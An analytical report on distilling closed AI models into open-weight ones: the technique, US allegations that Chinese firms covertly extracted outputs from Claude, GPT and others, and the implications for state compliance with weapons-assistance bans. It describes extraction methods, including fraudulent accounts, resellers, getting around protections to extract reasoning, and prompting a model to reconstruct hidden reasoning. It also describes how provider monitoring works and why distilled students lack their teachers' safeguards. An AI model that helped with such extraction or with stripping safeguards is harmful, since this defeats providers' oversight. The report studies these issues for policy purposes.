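# Distillation of closed AI models into open-weight models, and what it means for state compliance

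## How a closed model's outputs can train an open one

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. It picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese firm DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the firm's paper on a model it built from V3. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

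The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access to the outputs. Customers use the model through a chat window or an API, which lets software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model.

Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's service, so the provider can log the request, refuse it, compare it with requests from other accounts, or close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes software that searches the company's API traffic for suspicious patterns, but concedes that when the company bans an account, a new one takes its place. (Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a party to the dispute described in the following sections.) A provider can also withdraw a closed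 model. Once a model's weights are published, the provider loses all of these powers, because the copies run on other people's machines and nobody can recall them.

The safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm are divided in the same way. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training, which alters the weights, but not the filters and monitoring, which belong to the service around the model. In its own safety assessment, DeepSeek rates R1's inherent safety as moderate and reports a higher level once it adds its risk control system. It also warns that further training of a public model could compromise the protections inside it.

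### From matched probabilities to copied text

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique began as a way to save money. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) aimed to replace large image and speech classifiers, or groups of them, with small ones that were cheaper to run. The paper points out that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a network shown a picture of a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects what the network has learned about how things resemble each other.

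Such probabilities are usually so close to zero that they hardly affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors softened them. A classifier computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each class i, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 2 and 0 (invented numbers). At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002. At T = 4 they become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the resemblance between cars and trucks is now large enough to learn from. The developer runs the same picture through the student at the same temperature, obtains the student's probabilities q_i, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets:

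L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Its slope with respect to the student's logit for class i is (q_i − p_i)/T, so training lowers the logit of any class to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does, and raises the logit of any class to which it gives a lower one.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and his co-authors then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

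An API customer usually cannot do this. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers of a proprietary teacher such as GPT-5 or Claude receive only text, without access to its parameters, internal states or full probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, argues that distillation in the 2015 sense is impossible through an API and that "synthetic data" would better describe today's practice. People still say "distillation", and this report uses the word for both forms.

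The text-only form comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences and not just for the next word. With x for the source sentence, y for a possible translation, p for the teacher and q for the student, the loss would be

L = −Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible translation, far too many to compute. Kim and Rush therefore kept one, the translation ŷ that a search procedure found to be about the most probable under the teacher, which leaves

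L ≈ −log q(ŷ | x)

This is the ordinary training loss, the same as if a human translator had written ŷ. The method is to train a teacher, have it translate the training sentences, and train the student on its translations.

A distiller (whoever trains the student) who buys answers from a commercial model usually gets samples from the teacher's distribution, not the teacher's most probable answers. Kim and Rush observe in a footnote that sampling works too, since the average of −log q(y | x) over answers drawn from the teacher estimates the full sum. Hiding the probabilities therefore protects a teacher less than one might expect. A single answer shows only which token came next at each step, but over many answers the frequencies approach the teacher's probabilities. The distiller does need more text, because soft targets carry much more information per example. This is one reason the accusations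 against Chinese firms emphasize the number of exchanges.

### One prompt followed to a weight update

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a very small example of the kind of text involved. The question is how much 5+4 is. The response begins with a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. The trace starts from 5, adds 4 and arrives at 9, and a short worked solution follows. A distiller who sent that question to a teacher and got that response would store the two together as a training pair.

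In training, software gives the student the question and the response up to some point, say just before the first "9", and reads the student's probabilities for the next token. In this example, they are 0.5 for "9", 0.3 for "8" and 0.2 for "10" (the figures are again invented, and a real vocabulary is much larger). The teacher wrote "9", so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Each slope is the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for "9" and 0 for the others, so the slopes are −0.5 for "9", +0.3 for "8" and +0.2 for "10". One full step against those slopes raises the logit for "9" by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.3 and 0.2. The probabilities become roughly 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.38.

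Real training changes the logits only indirectly, by adjusting the model's weights. An algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, averaged over many examples, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The loss is calculated only on the tokens of the response, not the prompt, because the aim is for the model to answer like the teacher. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.

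According to a Reuters review of Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used the same procedure at a realistic scale. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

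### What distillers collect

The teacher's answers are the simplest training material. They teach content, format and style, but Chen and colleagues describe two weaknesses of imitating them. The student is trained only on good answers, so it doesn't learn what to avoid. It also trains on continuing the teacher's text but must continue its own in use, so an early mistake leads to situations its training didn't cover. Chen and colleagues therefore train the student on pairs of answers, with the teacher's marked as better and the student's own earlier answer as worse. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second network to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for answers the network can't distinguish from the teacher's. Both methods need only text from the teacher.

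On hard problems, reasoning traces teach a student model more than answers alone. If the answer to a competition question is a single number, the answer gives the student only a few tokens to learn from, while the trace gives thousands and shows how to reach the answer. Typical training sets have therefore come to include many more tokens per prompt. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists Stanford's Alpaca set of 2023 at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or about 190 tokens per prompt. It lists the OpenThoughts 3 reasoning set of 2025 at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

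*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that several providers, knowing the value of reasoning traces, now hide them or show only summaries. Distillers have ways around this. For example, Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. Such a reconstruction may differ from what the model first wrote, but it can still serve as training data.

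A student can train on records of a teacher's tool use as well as its reasoning. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) collected such records from four teachers, including the closed Claude Opus 4.6, and trained open Qwen3 students on them. At each turn, the teacher writes an analysis, a plan and a set of commands. Software runs the commands in a sealed-off computer environment and returns the terminal's output before the next turn begins. A student can learn from these records how to break up a job and what to do after an error message. It has no reason to memorise what the tools returned, so *AgentTune* (2026) leaves tool outputs out of the loss and trains its students only on the teacher's decisions. On one legal benchmark, this raised the student's score by 4.8 points compared with training on the full record.

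A teacher model can also grade the student's answers, in which case none of the teacher's prose needs to enter the training data. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers, a scoring procedure assigns each a number called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A program can check answers in mathematics, but somebody has to judge an essay or medical advice. A strong model can do this using a rubric, a list of criteria, and the student then learns that model's standard of quality. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ_k w_k s_k, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight.

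Using a closed model to grade an open model's answers during training can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a closed Gemini model graded a small open Qwen model through 50 training steps for about $12, and the number of validation answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model with five different graders and found that the results varied substantially. Lambert doubts that the strongest closed models do much of this grading. In his essay *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he calls model graders messy and the top models too expensive for the job.

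New tasks are the least obvious item. Reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems, and *Envs-FORGE* (2026) explains that training an agent requires working environments as well as prompts or transcripts, with tests that yield a reliable reward and a difficulty suited to the current student. Language models can write these environments. *ReSyn* (2026) has a model write small programs that generate puzzles and check the solutions. Training against the checkers improved the starting model's score on a reasoning benchmark by 14%, compared with 4% in a version with neither code nor checker. The teacher model supplies the task and a way to check answers, and the student learns from its own attempts. Anthropic sees two aims behind distillation campaigns, which are to collect high-quality responses for direct training and to gather tens of thousands of unique tasks.

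A single name probably doesn't fit all of this. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that much of what people call distillation involves long, multi-stage processes in which the original teacher's contribution is hard to isolate.

### What the student's developer must bring

Distillation nearly always starts from a base model, which has already learned language and much else through pre-training on an enormous body of text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens by the averages in its paper. It had pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, over three thousand times as many. A distiller doesn't have to do the pre-training, because it can start from an open-weight model that someone else has trained. DeepSeek used Qwen and Llama models from Alibaba and Meta, and the Shanghai researchers also started from a finished Qwen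 model.

Distillation still requires computing power. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, acknowledges that the result depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Reinforcement learning needs the most computing power. In the first such stage of R1's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, and each answer could run to 32,768 tokens. Those 512 answers had to come from the model being trained because reinforcement learning corrects the model's own habits. Lambert emphasizes that generating answers accounts for most of the cost of reinforcement learning and that another firm's model cannot do it. He says teacher data mainly helps start a new skill during fine-tuning, after which the student's developer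 still has to filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning.

### Theft of weights, and distillation at home

A thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers has the model itself, with all its capabilities, and can run it the same day. A distiller trains a separate student model without access to the teacher's weights. The student has its own architecture and parameters, often far fewer of them, and approximates the teacher mainly in the areas the distiller's queries covered. Theft also requires a security breach, while distillation uses a service that the provider sells to the public. Each request may look like ordinary use, and only the pattern across thousands of requests reveals the purpose. Calling distillation "stealing a model" confuses it with weight theft, and the remedies for one do little against the other. Stronger server security, for example, does not stop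 a customer from saving the model's outputs.

Distillation is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method and says leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A firm that distils its own model can use the teacher's full probabilities and internal states, and it needs no one's permission. A developer may also distil another firm's open-weight model where the licence allows. Distillation can even happen by accident. DeepSeek says its web data for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that it did not set out to collect them.

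Distillation is disputed when it uses a closed model's outputs against the provider's wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. The US government uses the term "adversarial distillation" for distillation without the provider's permission, usually through disguised access. The term appears in a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. A September 2026 notice from American security agencies, in MBTmag's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, describes distillation as a valid training method that companies can misuse to acquire a competitor's capabilities.

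Distillation complicates compliance for states once the student's weights are published. Suppose a state adopts a weapons-assistance ban, a rule that AI must not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction or mount serious cyberattacks, and enforces it well against its own firms. One of those firms runs a closed teacher, which makes this the originating state. A firm in another country, the releasing state, trains a student partly on the teacher's outputs and publishes the weights. The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, was under a year by the estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an open-weight model might soon match the teacher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and no one can reverse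 a release. If the student has a dangerous capability that the originating state kept behind safeguards, whether that state has complied with the ban depends on how much capability outputs transfer, whether that includes weapons-relevant skill, whether anyone can detect or prove the copying, and whether the ban requires a state to control its own firms or to prevent the capability from becoming available anywhere.

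## What American firms and agencies have alleged since 2025

Those who accuse a firm of adversarial distillation claim that people working for it used a closed model against the provider's rules, and that the firm then trained its own model on the outputs. The provider can collect evidence of the use on its own servers, but it cannot observe the training, which takes place on the distiller's machines. The training is what matters to a state with a weapons-assistance ban, because stored outputs alone give nobody else a model to download. The American accusers have so far published a good deal about access to their models but very little about training.

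### DeepSeek in 2025

The dispute began with R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, the model appeared to match OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of about $6 million, which alarmed and puzzled policymakers in Washington. At the end of that month OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it declined to describe the evidence. Bloomberg reported at about the same time that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had noticed people with apparent links to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The timing is consistent with distillation, since V3 and R1 came out shortly afterwards. But neither company published a prompt, an account record or a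 count, and a large paying customer could also use an API that heavily.

In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party judged it highly likely that the firm had used unlawful distillation. For this finding, the committee relied on OpenAI, which had told it that DeepSeek employees got around protections in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning, and also used the models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI's statement was more specific than its January one about what DeepSeek wanted the outputs for, but the allegation still came from OpenAI, and the records behind it stayed private.

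DeepSeek gave its most detailed answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper with its peer-review file. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the base model's training data included AI-written text from the web. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s news staff that he could not be completely sure the denial was true, but he found it plausible because other groups had reproduced much of DeepSeek's method without such examples.

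DeepSeek's and OpenAI's accounts conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning into R1's training. OpenAI had described DeepSeek employees using OpenAI's models, partly for grading and filtering, which a firm could do without adding any copied reasoning traces to its training set. Nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the full training data, so the review could test whether the published method was credible but not establish what DeepSeek had used.

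### The first counts

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the same House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs automatically and had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. Google reported that month that its Gemini model had also been attacked, but did not name the attacker. Lawfare puts the attack at 100,000 queries.

Later that month Anthropic published the most detailed allegation so far, saying that three Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the firms allegedly went through resellers.

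Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It said it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It compared the timing of the traffic it attributed to MiniMax with the firm's public product plans. It also said that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

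If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are strong evidence that people at these firms used Claude, but weaker evidence of why. A firm that wanted Claude to write its software would also switch to a better version on the day it came out. Anthropic published only one prompt, a paraphrase of the kind it had seen, and no logs that an outsider could check. It also had a motive to present the findings forcefully. It sells a competing product, and it argues in the same report that the campaigns strengthen the case for controls on chip exports to China, which it has long supported.

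Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told Fox News that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made "meaningful" and "substantial" gains, but that Anthropic could not say precisely how large they were. The three firms had not answered Fox News's requests for comment.

The split between the firms matters more than the total, because DeepSeek accounted for fewer than one in a hundred of the 16 million exchanges. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in its June 2026 report *Adversarial Distillation* that the volume was enormous. It cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the exchanges amounted to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even divided among the three firms, this would exceed by orders of magnitude the roughly 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Equal shares would in fact be about 8 to 21 times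 as large. At Lambert's average, DeepSeek's actual share comes to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. Anthropic also gave no dates for the DeepSeek campaign, so the February figures don't show how DeepSeek made R1 a year earlier.

In a White House memorandum on adversarial distillation on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

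Anthropic next accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of extracting Claude's responses, in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that between 22 April and 5 June the operators allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges, nearly twice the February total. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling this the "largest known distillation attack".

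The traffic would have averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might generate. This helps explain why the accusers put so much weight on links between accounts. Their case therefore depends on whether they grouped the accounts correctly, and only the provider has the data to check that.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

In mid-July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 outperformed it overall, according to Quartz (2026), and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a heist of American intellectual property.

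Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, pointed out that Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Researchers disagreed about whether the models' release dates made this possible.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic post by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, suggesting that the company had too little time to distill Fable. Xian wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable was in service before 1 July, which weakens this argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 24 June that the Commerce Department had placed export controls on Fable 5 about two weeks earlier, after which Anthropic shut off access for everyone. eWeek dates the restriction to 12 June.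 Anyone with access before then could have collected outputs more than a month before K3's launch.

A distiller also would not need to train the whole model on Fable's answers. Teacher data usually enters during fine-tuning, after the long pre-training stage (see the previous section), so there was time for a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs. Xian's point does weaken the stronger charge that most of K3's ability came from Fable, because most of the work on a model of that size must have been complete before Fable was available to copy.

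Users also posted screenshots in which K3 identified itself as Claude. These are poor evidence for the Fable claim, since a model can pick up another model's name from text on the web or from an older version. AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited* mentions a test by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that pointed to training on an older Claude model, not on Fable 5. If Anthropic's later claim that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude is right, a Kimi user who got such an answer may have been talking to Claude.

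### The September advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name the Beijing firm Zhipu uses abroad). The agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of the firms' development. They say the firms gained access through resellers, cloud platforms and pooled subscriptions.

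The advisory links student models to their alleged teachers in more detail than any earlier official statement. The agencies say Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train the earlier Kimi K2. They say Alibaba drew on Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT models for the coding and agentic functions of Step 4. According to the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

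The longest entry concerns DeepSeek, and its dates do not work. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, and they themselves date R1 to early 2025. V3 had come out in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve teachers did not yet exist for the public:

- Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the two Gemini 2.5 previews that spring, and Claude Sonnet 4 in May.
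- Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, which is after R1, after V3 and after the end of the period the agencies give.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only entries that clearly came early enough. (The list also has a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI did not use in that form.)

The agencies may have used the names R1 and V3 loosely, to include later versions. DeepSeek published an updated R1 in May 2025 and several updates of V3 that year, and most of the listed teachers could have contributed to one of those. Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period. Or someone may have combined a list of every American model that DeepSeek's accounts had used with the names of its two best-known products. Either way, DeepSeek may well have used all twelve models, but the list is not evidence of how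 it built the original R1, the model that started the dispute.

MiniMax's entry has a similar fault. The agencies say the firm used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. But M2 came out in late October and Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November, so only a later version of M2 could have benefited. Among the models the agencies say Moonshot distilled are GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have downloaded GPT-oss-20b and run it on its own machines without deceiving anybody.

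These errors suggest that the agencies compiled the lists from records of access and did not trace particular data into particular models, but they do not show that the central charge is false. The advisory contains no logs, samples or counts by firm that would let a reader check its claims. Its evidence also overlaps with the companies' own. For example, Anthropic's February report had already described MiniMax redirecting its traffic within 24 hours. The agencies may hold intelligence of their own, but repeating what a company has already published does not independently confirm it.

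The agencies say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the source of the figure, states that it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Many readers mistook it for the full cost of creating the model, but it would understate that cost even if DeepSeek had used no distilled data.

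The agencies add that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld observes that they present this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. In February, according to Particle News, Anthropic had noted no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government. The two statements are compatible, because the government could have known about the campaigns without coordinating them. In June, CNAS suggested that the efforts might be coordinated, since three firms had used similar methods. Anthropic's next report states that the firms were customers of the same resellers, which is a simpler explanation.

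### Anthropic's report on seven firms

Two days after the advisory came Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers distillation alongside hacking, fraud and other abuse. It attributes campaigns to seven Chinese firms. Five are also in the advisory. Xiaomi and SenseTime are new, and StepFun is missing. The figures, all for 2026, are far higher than February's:

| Firm | Period | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the firm did |
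|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collected reasoning traces for its Qwen models; used Claude to help build its training systems |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Answered some Kimi customers with Claude; saved some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Answered some of its customers with Claude; collected reasoning traces |
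| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Cleaned collected traces, graded answers and wrote training tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |
| SenseTime | not stated | not stated | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | not stated | not stated | Ran a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

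The counts total about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic says Alibaba's operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, too many to resemble a busy programmer's use. But the figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba is hard to reconcile with the June letter. If Alibaba had made only 28.8 million exchanges by 5 June, at least 120 million must have come in the following eight weeks. Either the campaign grew sharply after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, but the company does not say which.

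These totals also include exchanges that may not have been used for training. Some came from Alibaba's engineers using Claude to develop software, and others from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers, who got answers from Claude when they believed they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That would deceive the customers and breach Anthropic's terms, but it is distillation only if the firm saves the answers and trains on them. Anthropic claims only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion". For Zhipu, Anthropic gives a narrower figure of 770,609 exchanges that passed through a system for cleaning reasoning traces, out of more than 3 million in the same ten days.

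It is also uncertain how much of the traffic came from each firm. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If the firms share resellers, counting by account will sometimes attribute one firm's traffic to another, unless the contents of the requests show who sent them, as they apparently did in several cases. Anthropic describes relayed requests that contained customers' internal documents and passwords, including material from a Chinese state-owned enterprise and a Russian defence agency. This material gives reason to believe the attribution, but Anthropic could hardly publish logs that contain it.

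Anthropic is more definite about training than it was in February. It says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning traces into fine-tuning data and used them to distil Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows, but it could have learned this from the distillers' own conversations with Claude. SenseTime, for instance, allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs. If so, Anthropic's servers would hold a record of the training itself. Similar records from Alibaba would be much better evidence than any count of accounts, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

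The same report casts some doubt on the government's claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic says that of all the abuses it describes, only one distillation case involved Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned when the model's safeguards interfered. Moonshot's relayed traffic went overwhelmingly to Claude Opus, a less capable line of models. A few of those requests may have reached Fable, and the agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks. Still, Anthropic had good reason to report any large extraction from Fable by Moonshot, and its long account of Moonshot's conduct, published two days after the agencies alleged such an extraction, does not mention one.

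### Evidence from the Chinese side

The clearest evidence of training comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. In November 2026 Reuters reported on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Besides the Shanghai project that used answers from OpenAI's o1, the version carried by AsiaOne describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese. The researchers refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

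The papers confirm that Chinese developers, Alibaba among them, have trained models on the outputs of closed American ones. The developers reported this themselves, so nobody has to infer it from traffic. However, these projects were small and openly published, and their teacher models were well behind the best of their day, whereas Anthropic and the agencies complain of covert campaigns. A paper about improving a small Qwen model's multilingual ability does not show that Alibaba built its strongest models from 151 million covert exchanges with Claude.

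A few remarks by people in the industry suggest wider use. CNAS cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer, Zhang Chi, appeared to confirm that the practice was widespread. CNAS also argues from the firms' behaviour that competent companies in a fierce market would be making a remarkable mistake if they put this much effort into something that wasn't worthwhile. That is a fair reason to think the outputs are useful to them, but it doesn't establish how useful or for what. Some of the effort would have been worthwhile anyway, because the outputs could serve as cheap programming help or be sold to customers as answers.

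CNAS accepts that outsiders cannot measure the effect of distillation directly. They would have to train the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the firm's own training data nor the distilled data, and separate training runs at this scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing the finished models cannot isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closest to American ones at technical subjects such as programming, but this could be because they copied those skills or because their developers put most of their own effort there.

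The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through the economy, and a manufacturing policy package that eight agencies published in January 2026 includes guidance supporting it. None of them instructs a company to distil American models. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official familiar with the talks, the Chinese officials also said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

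The same official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The two governments and the companies have not yet published enough to show which account is right.

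## The case that distillation carries controlled capabilities abroad

Anthropic, OpenAI, the White House science office and several Washington think tanks hold that distillation does more than cost American firms money. In their view, it moves skills that the United States restrains at home into models that nobody restrains. They have made the case in pieces, across letters, memos and policy papers. Put in order, it has four premises:

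1. The best closed models can help with serious cyberattacks, and perhaps with biological or chemical weapons.
2. Their providers keep those skills in check with safeguards and with rules about who may use the models.
3. A student trained on the outputs picks up the skills without the checks.
4. If the student's developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the skills and nobody can withdraw them.

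An originating state that leaves its firms' outputs unguarded therefore has not controlled the capability, however strictly it polices what those firms do for their own customers. Advocates usually write about national security rather than compliance with a weapons-assistance ban, but their argument extends easily to compliance. It also doesn't depend on the disputed campaign figures, because one sufficiently capable student model would be enough to carry the capability abroad.

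### From a guarded teacher to an unguarded student

The clearest evidence that AI models have dangerous skills comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the model helped the developers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use such a model to look for the same bugs.

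A student model plausibly would not inherit its teacher's safeguards. The filters and monitoring stay with the provider, and the teacher's refusal training can reach the student only through refusals in the training data. A distiller who asks for software and mathematical proofs will collect few refusals, and can delete those. The student's developer would then have to add its own refusal training. Anthropic doubts that Chinese developers take this seriously enough. It says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

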